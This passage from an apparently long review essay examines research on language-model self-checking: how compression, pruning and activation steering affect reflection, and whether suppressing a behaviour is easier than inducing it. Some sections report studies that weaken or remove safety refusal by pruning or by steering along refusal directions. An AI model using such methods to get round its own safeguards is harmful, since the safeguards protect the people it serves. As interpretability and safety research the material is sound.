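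If this explanation is right, the amount of repair depends on how much opposition there was to begin with. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found a pattern that fits when they compared six sizes of one model on a simple task, working out which of two people in a sentence receives a drink. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, had far more opposition to begin with than the largest, with 12 billion. When they removed heads worth 0.5 points of the score, the smallest model made up the whole loss and slightly more, while the largest still lost 0.38.

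Retrieving a name is not self-checking, and the larger model was easier to disrupt here but harder to disrupt in the Countdown experiments. The two Countdown models also differed in training, since only the smaller one had extensive training on the puzzle. Size alone is probably a poor guide to how easily self-checking breaks.

### Does compression damage self-checking first?

Like the researchers who studied brain lesions, Lee and colleagues chose which parts to examine, so damage to the whole model is a fairer test of whether self-checking is unusually fragile. Developers routinely cause such damage when they compress models to make them cheaper to run, either by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation) or by removing weights or whole layers (pruning).

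Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, compressed eight models to 4 bits per weight and tested them on nine datasets. Depending on the method, accuracy fell in 76% to 85% of cases, while calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose in only 58% to 67%. These figures don't show how much either one worsened, but they don't suggest that calibration fails first.

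Calibration error can also rise just because a model becomes less accurate. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a very small model was right 49% of the time with an average confidence of 68%. At 4 bits, its accuracy fell while its confidence stayed the same, so its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.33.

Adjusting the criterion can deal with much of this. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested three models that answered only when they were confident enough. Compressing them to 4 bits lowered their accuracy by about three points. Once the researchers reset the confidence threshold for the compressed models, the error risk stayed below its 10% limit. Compression had a larger effect on how many questions the models answered.

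Sensitivity seems to survive mild compression fairly well. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave one model the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at about 5 bits. The area under the ROC curve, averaged over four subject areas, was 0.67 at 16 bits and 0.66 at 5. For arts questions, the area under the curve rose slightly after compression, but metacognitive efficiency, the ratio used to test the brain-damaged patients, fell from 1.54 to 0.61. The ratio divides one small, unstable number by another, so it can swing widely even when the model's monitoring has changed little.

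Removing whole layers does far more harm, and ordinary abilities can be lost first. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small models. The models kept at most 7% of their original maths scores. On a test that rewarded both refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones, they kept 29% to 64% of their original score, after a correction for chance. Refusal, like self-checking, is a learned control on what a model writes. However, the scoring favoured refusal, because a refusal needed only one of 27 stock phrases near the start of the reply, while a maths answer needed every step to be right.

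Refusal also seems to depend on many parts. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) identified 30 components that looked critical to refusal in a model that reads images and text. With half its weights pruned and those 30 components removed, the model properly refused 32.5% of harmful requests, compared with 32.6% when random components were removed instead. But some parts evidently matter more than others. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) pruned 30% of another model while protecting the circuits relevant to refusal. The model's accuracy at deciding what to refuse was 74%, but only 58% after ordinary pruning. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also cites cases in which compression made models refuse more.

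### Damage that produces more reflection

Pruning can make a model reflect more. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned models that write out long reasoning before they answer, then tested each on maths problems it had solved before pruning.

| Model | Weights removed | Right | Never finished | Finished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
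| | 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 50% | 89.2% | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| | 60% | 74.3% | 16.4% | 9.3% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 50% | 79.3% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| | 60% | 63.6% | 29.8% | 6.6% |

Nearly all the extra failures were attempts that the models never finished. At 60% pruning, about 40% of the two DeepSeek models' unfinished attempts on this test already contained the right answer, usually within about the first eighth of the text. The models then went back over earlier steps, often in loops, until they ran out of space.

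The pruned models could still recognise when to stop. When Nguyen and colleagues fed the pruned 7B DeepSeek model the original model's reasoning, it gave the marker that ends the reasoning a probability above 0.92 at the right place. This held up to 60% pruning but broke down at 70%. When the model generated its own text, however, it failed to reach such a place more often as pruning increased. The researchers partly repaired the damage by steering the pruned models towards finishing, which made them stop sooner and score higher.

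Milder pruning has a similar effect on easy problems. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model wrote twice as much reasoning as the original on school maths problems, and its accuracy was two points lower.

Pruning a model and removing the Countdown model's three heads both led to more checking that achieved less. Someone who measured self-checking by counting how often a model writes "wait" could therefore conclude that pruning improves it. The damaged Countdown model would also score well on this measure, because it keeps rejecting answers and trying again.

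### Random directions

Adding a random direction to the activation is closer to pure noise than compression is. Researchers have reported that such steering can make models more willing to comply with harmful requests. In *Angular Steering* (2025), Vu and Nguyen found little sign of this using a method that rotates the activation within a chosen plane. Rotation in a plane selected for refusal moved models from refusing to complying and back again, but rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models.

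The two results may conflict less than they seem, because a random rotation changes an activation very little, while a researcher can make an added random vector as large as they like. A rotation changes only the part of the activation that lies in the plane of rotation. If the activation has d numbers, a random plane contains on average 2/d of its squared length. With d = 4,000, the part in the plane is about 2.2% as long as the whole activation, so even a half turn moves the activation by only about 4.5% of its length. Vu and Nguyen repeated the rotation throughout the model, but each rotation still made only a tiny change.

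Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, compared pushes of equal size on a small model's activations. They pushed either against three chosen directions at once or in a random direction, and each push made the activation about one and a half times as long. The prompts included everyday tasks such as writing a soup recipe. Pushing against the chosen directions reduced 7 of 72 replies to placeholder text, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random pushes. The random pushes still did some harm, making the model's vocabulary about a third less varied.

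Fisher's model would predict roughly this, since most of a random push is wasted when there are thousands of dimensions. Neither experiment required a model to find its own mistakes, so they don't show how large a random push self-checking can withstand.

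## Steering a language model towards and away from reflection

Steering a model in a random direction has little effect, but a researcher who has found the direction associated with reflection can use it to make the model reflect more or less. Chang and colleagues did both, and based on the results they claim that reflection is easier to suppress than to induce.

### Three levels of reflection

The experiments tested two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma3-4B, on school maths problems. Each problem came with a worked solution containing a planted error, like the one about John's drive, followed by one of nine words or symbols. Three of these are cues to recheck the solution, three are neutral, and three are cues to answer immediately. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

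| Level | What followed the solution | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered reflection | "Wait", "Alternatively", "Check" | 0.397 | 0.586 |
| Intrinsic reflection | An end-of-text marker, "#", "%" | 0.295 | 0.335 |
| No reflection | "Answer", "Result", "Output" | 0.051 | 0.147 |

The direction from one level to another is the difference between their average activations at the added word. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for the reflective words and (1, 2) for the words that ask for an answer. The direction from no reflection to triggered reflection would be (2, −1). Adding it to an activation of (1, 2) gives (3, 1), so the model should continue as if it had read a reflective word. Subtracting it from (3, 1) gives (1, 2), which should have the opposite effect. The researchers changed one layer at a time and measured accuracy after each change.

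Steering the model towards reflection generally raised accuracy, though always by less than using a reflective word did, and steering it away generally lowered accuracy by a larger amount. Chang and colleagues suggest that a "stop" signal is enough to end reflection, whereas reflecting requires the model to go back over its reasoning and revise it. They compare this with human thought but offer no evidence for the comparison.

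### Room to rise and room to fall

The experiment included two upward pushes and two downward ones, from different starting points. The next table shows how much accuracy would have changed if each push had taken the model exactly to the average for its target level.

| Word after the solution | Direction of the push | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-text marker | No reflection to triggered | +0.069 | +0.334 |
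| "Answer" | No reflection to intrinsic | +0.258 | +0.178 |
| "Wait" | Triggered to no reflection | −0.309 | −0.440 |
| End-of-text marker | Intrinsic to no reflection | −0.277 | −0.105 |

For Qwen, perfect steering would have lowered accuracy by 0.29 on average when suppressing reflection and raised it by 0.16 when encouraging it, so suppression would have looked nearly twice as powerful. For Gemma, the two averages are almost equal, at 0.27 and 0.26.

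The results for each model therefore need to be read separately, whereas Chang and colleagues draw a single conclusion from both. Measured from the end-of-text marker, Qwen has four times as much room to fall as to rise, so a larger fall is unsurprising. Gemma has three times as much room to rise as to fall, so if suppressing reflection still moves it further than encouraging reflection does, the difference is probably real.

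"Alternatively" took Qwen to 0.470 and Gemma to 0.684, so both models could rise further than the averages suggest. But even if 0.470 is Qwen's upper limit, it could rise only half as far from its result with the end-of-text marker as it could fall.

The upward and downward pushes were also not equal and opposite. From the end-of-text marker, the upward push used the difference between no reflection and triggered reflection, while the downward push used the difference between intrinsic reflection and no reflection. From the other two starting words, the upward push covered one level and the downward push covered two. Adding and subtracting the same vector would have made a cleaner comparison.

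### Stopping the work or stopping the check

The "stop" signal is a plausible explanation, but it may have stopped the models from doing any further work, not just checking. In one problem, Janet has nine eggs left and sells them for $2 each, and the planted solution ends with the wrong total of $9. When the next word was "Answer", both models replied 9. To reply 18, a model would have had to do the multiplication without writing it down. Even a model that detects the error can fail here, because it has no space to correct it.

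Chang and colleagues also searched the models' vocabularies for other words whose activations lay in the same direction as those of the known reflective words. For Qwen, "Then" and "Meanwhile" were among the top five, and "Then" led to an accuracy of about 0.46, compared with 0.36 for "Wait". On Gemma, "Furthermore", which they found by a simpler method, did as well as "Wait". All three words lead into more text without implying a mistake, so again the direction may have more to do with continuing than with doubting. Doubt does seem to help Gemma, though, which scored 0.703 after "Oops", higher than after any of the three original reflective words.

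"Wait" is also ambiguous. After the egg problem, Qwen continued it with "2 seconds for the answer", which reads as a request for patience.

The scoring also exaggerates the value of reflection, because a reply counted as right if the correct number appeared anywhere in it, and longer replies contain more numbers. On a problem whose answer was 3, Qwen responded to the end-of-text marker with a numbered list. It concluded that the answer was 3, but the reply would have counted as right even with a wrong conclusion, because the third item was labelled 3.

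Chang and colleagues planted the errors to keep the experiment controlled, and they did not study self-reflection. Steering that works when a model checks someone else's solution may have a weaker or different effect when it checks its own, as Tsui's results suggest.

### Steering a model's own reasoning

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) computed their direction from text the models generated themselves. They compared the activation just before a model wrote "wait", often at a full stop, with activations at the same kind of punctuation where no reflection followed within the next 100 tokens (words or parts of words). This controls for the word itself, which Chang and colleagues had to vary to create their three levels. The paper has since appeared in a journal as *Probing and Controlling Self-Reflection in Language Models* (2026).

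The researchers first tested whether a model reflects before it is trained to reason at length. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in only 0.6% of cases. They then gave it reasoning written by a version of the same model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They cut this text off just before the trained version wrote "wait". Continuing from that point, the original model reflected 18.6% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the trained version.

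That rise occurred without steering. It shows that the untrained model can sometimes identify where a reflection belongs. But a model that has learned to predict text will also imitate the style of what it has just read, so it may write "wait" in the right place without having found a mistake.

For steering, they replaced the activation h with

h + αv(h·v),

where v is the reflection direction and h·v measures how far the activation already points along it. The size of the push therefore depends on the activation. Suppose h·v is +2 where the model is about to check its work and −1 elsewhere, a difference of 3. If v has length 1 and α is 0.5, the values become +3 and −1.5, a difference of 4.5. A fixed push would have moved both values by the same amount and left the difference at 3. In principle, then, this kind of steering can make a model more selective about when it reflects, as well as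 more inclined to do so.

The table shows accuracy for two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions.

| Model | Test | No steering | Towards reflection | Away from reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | MATH-500 | 84.1% | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| | AIME 2024 | 29.2% | 33.5% | 27.3% |
| | GPQA Diamond | 14.0% | 18.9% | 13.8% |
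| 7 billion weights | MATH-500 | 92.7% | 93.5% | 91.2% |
| | AIME 2024 | 55.8% | 58.2% | 52.9% |
| | GPQA Diamond | 27.1% | 34.6% | 26.5% |

Enhancement had the larger effect on accuracy here, raising it by 3.9 points on average, while suppression lowered it by 1.3. Suppression also shortened the output by 11% to 32%. The largest reduction was on MATH-500 with the 7-billion-weight model, where accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

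The gains were even larger in some models without this reasoning training. Qwen2.5-7B went from 44.8% to 56.8% on MATH-500, and Llama 3.1 8B from 44.0% to 57.7%. Adding the word "wait" instead raised Qwen's score by about one point and lowered Llama's by four. Chang and colleagues had found that words worked better than steering, but they steered at one position, whereas Zhu and colleagues modified the activations while the model wrote its own reasoning.

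These results don't show that enhancement is intrinsically easier. The researchers used a tenth of the data to choose the strength of each steering intervention, and a strength chosen to shorten the output without losing accuracy will do little harm. They also report no suppression results for the models without reasoning training, which would have had hardly any reflection to suppress.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the models catching mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B's replies on MATH-500 doubled in length, so the model may simply have written out more steps. The 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model scored below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer. Some of its improvement may have come from better formatting, as it did when Gan and Isola changed weights at random.

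The effect of steering strength, α, fits one prediction of Fisher's model. When Zhu and colleagues varied α from −1 to 1 on the smaller DeepSeek model, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at an α of only 0.03, then declined as the model reflected too much. But negative values mostly shortened replies without reducing accuracy, whereas Fisher's model predicts more damage as α becomes more negative.

### Equal pushes in opposite directions

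Yan, Sun and Weng (2025) made the fairest comparison in *ReflCtrl*, where they steered models towards and away from reflection with the same vector at the same strength. They split each model's reasoning into steps at the blank lines and labelled a step as reflection if it contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me think". The vector is the average activation at the start of reflective steps minus the average at the start of other steps. They added or subtracted it only when the model began a new step, because strong steering at every token did much more damage in both directions.

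For the weakest of their three models, a Llama model with 8 billion weights trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, pushes of strength 0.48 had these effects:

| Test | Accuracy, away | Accuracy, towards | Tokens, away | Tokens, towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | −0.6 points | +0.2 points | −563 | +1,981 |
| MATH-500 | −1.5 | +0.9 | −877 | +2,017 |
| Accounting | −3.1 | +0.8 | −429 | +710 |
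| Computer science | −4.6 | +0.7 | −208 | +605 |
| Formal logic | −1.1 | +0.6 | −791 | +1,175 |

The accuracy columns support Chang and colleagues. Steering away from reflection lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 points, more than three times the average gain of 0.6 from steering towards it. Yet for all three models on all five tests, the push towards reflection added more text than the equal push away removed. Judged by text length, reflection was easier to induce than to suppress.

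Diminishing returns would explain both results. Suppose each check catches half of the remaining errors that the model can fix. One check then catches 50% of the fixable errors, two catch 75%, and three catch 87.5%. For a model that makes two checks, removing one lowers the share caught by 25 points and adding one raises it by 12.5, although the two changes are equally easy to make. A model that has already learned to check its work several times will therefore lose more from removing a check than it gains from adding one, whatever its internal mechanism.

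The scores of the other two models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, changed by at most 1.3 points at this strength, and some rose slightly when reflection was suppressed. The asymmetry in accuracy is therefore clear in only one of the three models.

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found an asymmetry in the other direction. They steered three 32-billion-parameter models just after each had proposed an answer, when it could either stop or recheck its work. To find a direction for confidence, they asked the models at many such points to rate their confidence from 0 to 9, then subtracted the average activation for low confidence from the average for high confidence.

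Pushing towards low confidence raised the probability that the next word was "Wait", "But" or something similar by 0.36 to 0.42. Pushing towards high confidence lowered it by 0.22 to 0.34. But half of the test positions were final answers, after which these models reconsider at most about 2% of the time. This left more room to induce reflection than to suppress it, whereas Qwen's results had more room for suppression. When steering continued for the rest of the reply, the effects were closer to equal. On average, the models proposed an answer 4.75 more times when pushed towards low confidence and 4.18 fewer times when pushed towards high confidence.

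Cheng and colleagues also steered models along a second direction, based on whether a model had stopped or continued after an answer. This changed the probability of reconsidering an answer about as much as the confidence direction did, but changed the models' stated confidence far less. Steering can evidently make a model reconsider an answer without making it much less sure of it.

The best amount of reflection may also vary within a reply, and a constant push in either direction cannot adjust for this. *CyclicReflex* (Fan et al., 2026) alternately raised and lowered the scores of reflection words as the model wrote, which improved accuracy in models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights.

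### Redundant checks and disabled ones

The largest saving that Yan and colleagues highlight is 33.6% of reasoning tokens, for the 14-billion-weight model on accounting questions. They doubled the strength of the push away from reflection, and accuracy rose from 77.8% to 78.5%. On school maths, the same push reduced reasoning tokens by 43% and accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The checks it removed may have been redundant.

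Most reflection looks redundant. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models and treated everything after the first proposed answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that 84% to 89% of solutions contained only one distinct answer, which the models proposed five to nine times on average.

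But these figures also mean that a model could lose its self-checking entirely with little effect on its score. Suppose its first answer is right on 900 of 1,000 problems, and reflection corrects 20 of the other 100 without spoiling any right answers. Accuracy is 92% with reflection and 90% without it. The two-point drop from disabling every useful check is easy to miss or dismiss as small, even though removing only redundant checks would cause no drop at all.

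If the same model were given 1,000 solutions that are all wrong, as in Chang and colleagues' experiment, and still corrected a fifth of them, disabling its checks would lower its accuracy by 20 points instead of two. This difference could explain much of the apparent conflict between their result and the token savings. Checking is essential when errors are planted but mostly unnecessary on ordinary problems. Using only wrong solutions also hides reflection's drawbacks, because there are no right answers for it to spoil.

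Some of the checks that Yan and colleagues removed were useful. At the steering strength that did not lower the 14-billion-weight model's accounting score, the Llama model lost 6.4 points on accounting and 7.7 on computer science. These losses are larger than the whole benefit that Kang and colleagues found for reflection after a first answer. The tests and models differ, but the steering may also have removed corrections that the Llama model would have made before reaching its first answer.

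The steered Llama model still reflected, and did so more on hard questions than on easy ones, so steering seems to have made its criterion for reflecting stricter rather than reduced its sensitivity. The reflection direction also carries information about whether an answer is right. A classifier that used only the activation's position along this direction at each layer separated right from wrong answers with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77 for the Llama model and 0.85 for the 14-billion-weight model, but only 0.56, little better than guessing, for the 32-billion-weight model.

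Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, tried to suppress reflection without harming the rest of a model's reasoning. Reflective passages differ from others in content, position and length as well, so the difference between their average activations includes these differences too. The researchers used the average activation over both kinds of passage as a rough estimate of what all reasoning has in common, and removed any part of the reflection direction that lay along this average. They then scaled down the activation's component along the cleaned direction. At their usual setting, a component of 10 becomes 7 and a component of 1 becomes 0.7, so the intervention changes little where there is little reflection to remove.

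This cut reasoning tokens by an average of 16.9% across three models and two tests, ranging from 6.6% to 26.4%. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the main model, it cut tokens by 21.8% on MATH-500, and accuracy fell by 0.1 points. A statistical test supported the conclusion that the true change was within one point either way. On GPQA Diamond the reduction in tokens was similar, but accuracy fell by 1.5 points and the same test did not rule out a larger loss. On 500 fresh maths problems, the model used 21% fewer tokens and lost 0.6 points, but the test did not establish that the true change was within one point.

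Even that standard may be too loose for self-checking. In the invented example, reflection corrects 20 answers in 1,000, so a loss of one percentage point of accuracy would mean losing half of those corrections. Yan et al. and Hu et al. report accuracy and length. A more direct test would collect problems that the model first answers wrongly and count how many it still corrects when reflection is suppressed.

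Without the step that separates reflection from general reasoning, the same method cut token use on GPQA Diamond by 43.4%, twice the reduction achieved with it, but accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.2%. This suggests that cruder ways of suppressing reflection also suppress useful reasoning, and that some of the harm they do comes from this rather than from lost self-checking. The accuracy difference is seven questions out of 198, so it could easily be partly chance. When Hu and colleagues instead applied a fixed push against reflection at the same layers, the model wrote 28% more.

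Of these interventions, completely removing the component along the cleaned direction is the closest to an ablation. On MATH-500 it reduced token use by 26.5%, slightly less than a milder setting, and lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5%. About 1% of replies collapsed into repetition. The model still wrote nearly three-quarters of its usual reasoning, so any checking it does probably doesn't depend on that direction alone.

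## Steering other behaviours: is the asymmetry general, and is it real?

If almost any behaviour is easier to suppress than to induce, we can learn little about self-checking in particular from the results on reflection. Researchers have also steered models towards and away from facts, bulleted lists, analogies and refusals. Suppression often looks easier in these experiments, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how researchers measured it, and some behaviours are harder to suppress than to induce.

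### Replacing one fact with another

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, titled one appendix "Suppression Is Easy; Steering Is Hard". They studied how Gemma-2-2B, a small model, completes prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". An attribution graph for such a prompt shows which of the model's features contributed to the answer. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The Dallas graph had 1,182 features, and the researchers' program sorted 458 of them into eight groups, including "Texas" and "say Austin".

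They then tried to replace one answer with another. To change Indianapolis to Saint Paul, for example, they turned down the features for Indiana and turned up those for Minnesota. They did this for all 2,450 ordered pairs of 50 states, and for smaller sets of questions about authors, company founders and painters. As a control, they repeated the swaps with the same number of random features from the same layers, chosen from outside the relevant groups.

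| Questions | Chosen features: old answer removed | Chosen features: new answer installed | Random features: old answer removed | Random features: new answer installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 31.4% | 83.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors | 64.4% | 6.7% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 64.4% | 23.5% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 4.4% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

Birardi and Paulo explain that steering any set of features that covers the circuit behind the old answer suppresses that answer, whatever those features represent. The new answer appears only if the amplified features represent that particular answer.

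The random features almost never installed the right answer, which supports the point about specificity. The point about coverage fits less well, because in three of the four sets the random features removed the old answer more often than the chosen features did, even though they came from outside the groups that represent it. They probably disrupted the model in general. Every swap also turned some features up by a factor of 20, which may have caused much of the disruption. For capitals, swaps with the chosen features most often replaced the old answer with generic or incoherent text, in 63.3% of pairs.

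Removal is also an easier standard to meet. An intervention that made the model name one of the 50 capitals at random would drop the old answer 98% of the time and give the intended new one 2% of the time. Comparing chosen features with random ones accounts for this. For capitals, choosing the features added 9 percentage points to removal and 27 to installation, so knowing what the features represent helped mainly with installation.

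Installation became far more reliable when Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of feature groups for each pair and, where a swap failed, searched for a better strength. The best settings installed the new answer for 72.8% of the capital pairs and 77.8% of the author pairs. The successful strengths clustered around 2.4 and 6.9, well below the standard 20, so the standard strength had often overshot, as Fisher's model would predict.

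Part of that gain comes from keeping the best of many attempts. But when the researchers searched over strengths for the random features too, and kept the best of three random sets, they installed the new capital in only 0.7% of cases. (That figure should not be below the 4.6% for single random sets, so the scoring may have differed, but both are low.)

Installing a new answer did not need a large intervention, either. In one test, the researchers tried to replace each of the other 49 state capitals with Austin. Hand-picked features succeeded for 38 of them, with an average of four features amplified at a time, while the 100 most influential features succeeded for only six. Finding the right features is the slow part. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph, while their program takes 14 to 24 minutes to generate and sort one.

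### Five habits of one model

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) steered a model with 4 billion weights by changing the weights instead of the activations. Rosser calculated how the weights would have to change to fit each of 5,000 training examples better, then looked for changes that many examples had in common. Adding or subtracting one of these shared changes made a particular behaviour more or less frequent.

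The table shows the largest effect in each direction across five steering strengths, measured on 100 questions per habit. "Asking for missing input" (labelled "refusal" in the paper) means replying "Please provide the input" when a task arrives without its content. This habit is the closest to self-checking, because the model has to notice a problem before it continues.

| Habit | Unsteered | Highest | Lowest | Room used upwards | Room used downwards |
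|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 39% | 51% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Code | 42% | 58% | 28% | 28% | 33% |
| Asking for missing input | 50% | 55% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Bulleted lists | 33% | 94% | 0% | 91% | 100% |
| Numbered lists | 58% | 59% | 8% | 2% | 86% |

To correct for headroom, the last two columns show each rise or fall as a percentage of the largest possible change in that direction from the unsteered rate. Use of bulleted lists, for example, rose by 61 points out of a possible 67, or 91%.

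Steering reduced code only to 28%, so Rosser's conclusion that it suppressed all five habits "to near zero" is too strong. The asymmetry remains, however. The unsteered rates average 44%, which leaves more room to rise than to fall, so correcting for headroom increases the ratio of the average fall to the average rise from about 2 to about 2.8.

But the correction assumes that every habit could reach 100%. Only about 60 of each 100 questions invited the habit, and the rest were neutral. If a habit can appear only where a question invites it, its real limit is nearer 60%. With that limit, steering upwards produced half of the possible increase in asking for missing input, instead of a tenth, and 89% of the possible increase in code. Numbered lists had only two points left to gain. Bulleted lists clearly have a higher limit, because almost any answer can use bullets, but asking for missing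 input makes sense only when something is missing. Self-checking has a similar limit, because a model can't correct more errors than it makes.

The measured drops in these habits may also be exaggerated. Rosser detected the habits with simple text patterns, such as a first line that starts with "Yes" or "No". Gibberish doesn't match these patterns, so it counts as successful suppression. The model did lose coherence under the strongest steering of yes/no answers. When it stopped asking for missing input, it replied "Okay." instead, which is no more useful than asking.

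### Percentage points, shares of room and odds

Dividing by headroom can also overcorrect. A language model turns a score for each possible next word into a probability p, and adding a fixed amount to one word's score multiplies that word's odds, p/(1 − p), by a fixed factor.

Suppose a behaviour occurs 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. An upward push triples the odds, and an equal downward push divides them by three. The upward push raises the rate to 96.4% (27 to 1), while the downward push lowers it to 75% (3 to 1).

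| Measure | Push up | Push down |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +6.4 | −15 |
| Share of available room | 64% | 17% |
| Factor by which the odds change | 3 | 3 |

Suppression looks more than twice as effective as induction in percentage points, but induction looks nearly four times as effective as a share of the possible change. Only the odds show that the two pushes were equal. The three measures conflict least when the behaviour starts near 50%, so choosing test questions with that baseline is safer than correcting the scores afterwards.

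In Rosser's experiment, steering raised or lowered the odds of code by a factor of 1.9, depending on the direction. It raised the odds of asking for missing input by a factor of only 1.2, but lowered them to zero. The choice of scale can't explain so large an asymmetry, though a low ceiling or incoherent replies still might.

An asymmetry can also remain when the starting point is balanced. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups of people to save. They added a sentence such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group, then the same sentence naming the other, and compared how much each changed the log-odds of the model's choice. They also adapted an existing test of social bias in the same way. Where a model had no detectable initial preference, the two sentences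 had significantly different effects in 44% of cases in the moral-choice task and 39% in the social bias test.

Pushing a model away from one group means pushing it towards the other, so these asymmetries are not evidence that suppression is easier. Their direction also varied between tasks: models with a strong initial preference were easier to push away from it on the social bias test, but easier to push further towards it in the task about saving people. Between 10% and 18% of the significant effects on these two tests went in the opposite direction to the one the sentence was meant to produce. Asymmetries are therefore common enough that finding one for reflection would not, by itself, show that self-checking is fragile.

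### Behaviours that move both ways or resist suppression

Steering can increase or reduce a model's use of analogies by about the same amount. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that adding a direction associated with analogies to a model's activations raised the analogy score from 2.74 to 3.53. Subtracting the direction on prompts that naturally elicit analogies lowered the score from 3.22 to 2.41. The rise of 0.79 and the fall of 0.81 may be so close because the suppression prompts already elicited plenty of analogies to remove. Random vectors of the same length had no effect on the overall score.

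Refusal can also be symmetric, depending on its cause. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) distinguish safety refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request because of its training, from general refusal, in which it may decline any request. In two small models, a single direction was enough to raise or lower safety refusal reliably. The researchers counted only coherent replies as successes, so incoherent output does not explain the result.

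General refusal was hard to control even when the researchers used five directions together. In the Llama model, the benefit of using more directions mostly levelled off after three, but removing them did little to stop refusals. In the Qwen model, removing them affected refusal but also made many replies incoherent. The suppression tests included an explicit instruction to refuse everything. Perhaps that instruction is harder to override because it stays in the prompt, where the model can use it at every word. Prompted reflection might likewise be harder to suppress than reflection that comes from training.

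Suppressing a behaviour can also be difficult when the model does it by default. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered models towards different levels of a classification of learning tasks, from simple recall to evaluation. The main method scored 1.40 out of 2 on evaluation, but every method scored below 0.51 on recall. The paper attributes the low recall scores to the model's tendency to elaborate, which steering has to suppress to produce a plain recall answer.

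Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They trained vectors for hundreds of concepts, such as terms related to online gambling, and used the same vectors to add each concept to a model's replies or keep it out. They also tried both with prompts. Their score, from 0 to 2, combines how well a reply adds or avoids the concept, how fluent it is, and how well it follows the user's instruction.

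| Model size (weights) | Vector: add | Vector: suppress | Prompt: add | Prompt: suppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.40 |
| 9 billion | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.45 |
| 12 billion | 1.23 | 1.04 | 1.49 | 1.30 |
| 27 billion | 1.27 | 1.03 | 1.55 | 1.26 |

Suppressing a concept scored higher than adding one in the two smaller models and lower in the two larger ones. Prompting produced the same reversal, which suggests that the vectors do not cause it. Model size may not cause it either, because the larger models also belonged to a newer family, wrote longer replies and faced a different set of concepts. The two tests also had different starting points, since only the prompts in the suppression test asked for the concept. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that suppression is easier.

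### What a fair test needs

Adding a random control can reverse the conclusion about asymmetry. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards and away from a behaviour labelled "social", with 100 matched runs in each condition. Steering in a random direction also lowered the behaviour, by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. The paper reports the chosen direction's effects relative to this random steering, and adding the random direction's own effect gives the effects relative to no steering.

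| Strength | Compared with | Towards | Away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No steering | +17.1 | −24.4 |
| | Random direction | +23.7 | −17.8 |
| 32 | No steering | +26.1 | −32.7 |
| | Random direction | +33.9 | −24.9 |

Suppression looks stronger than induction when both are compared with no steering, but weaker when both are compared with a random push. If any disturbance tends to reduce a behaviour, the comparison with no steering overstates the effect of suppression and understates that of induction. The experiment used only one random direction, which may not be typical. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random vectors, each the same length as the steering vector, and subtracted their effect on each test item. Its main estimate varied only from 4.84 to 5.06 across the five.

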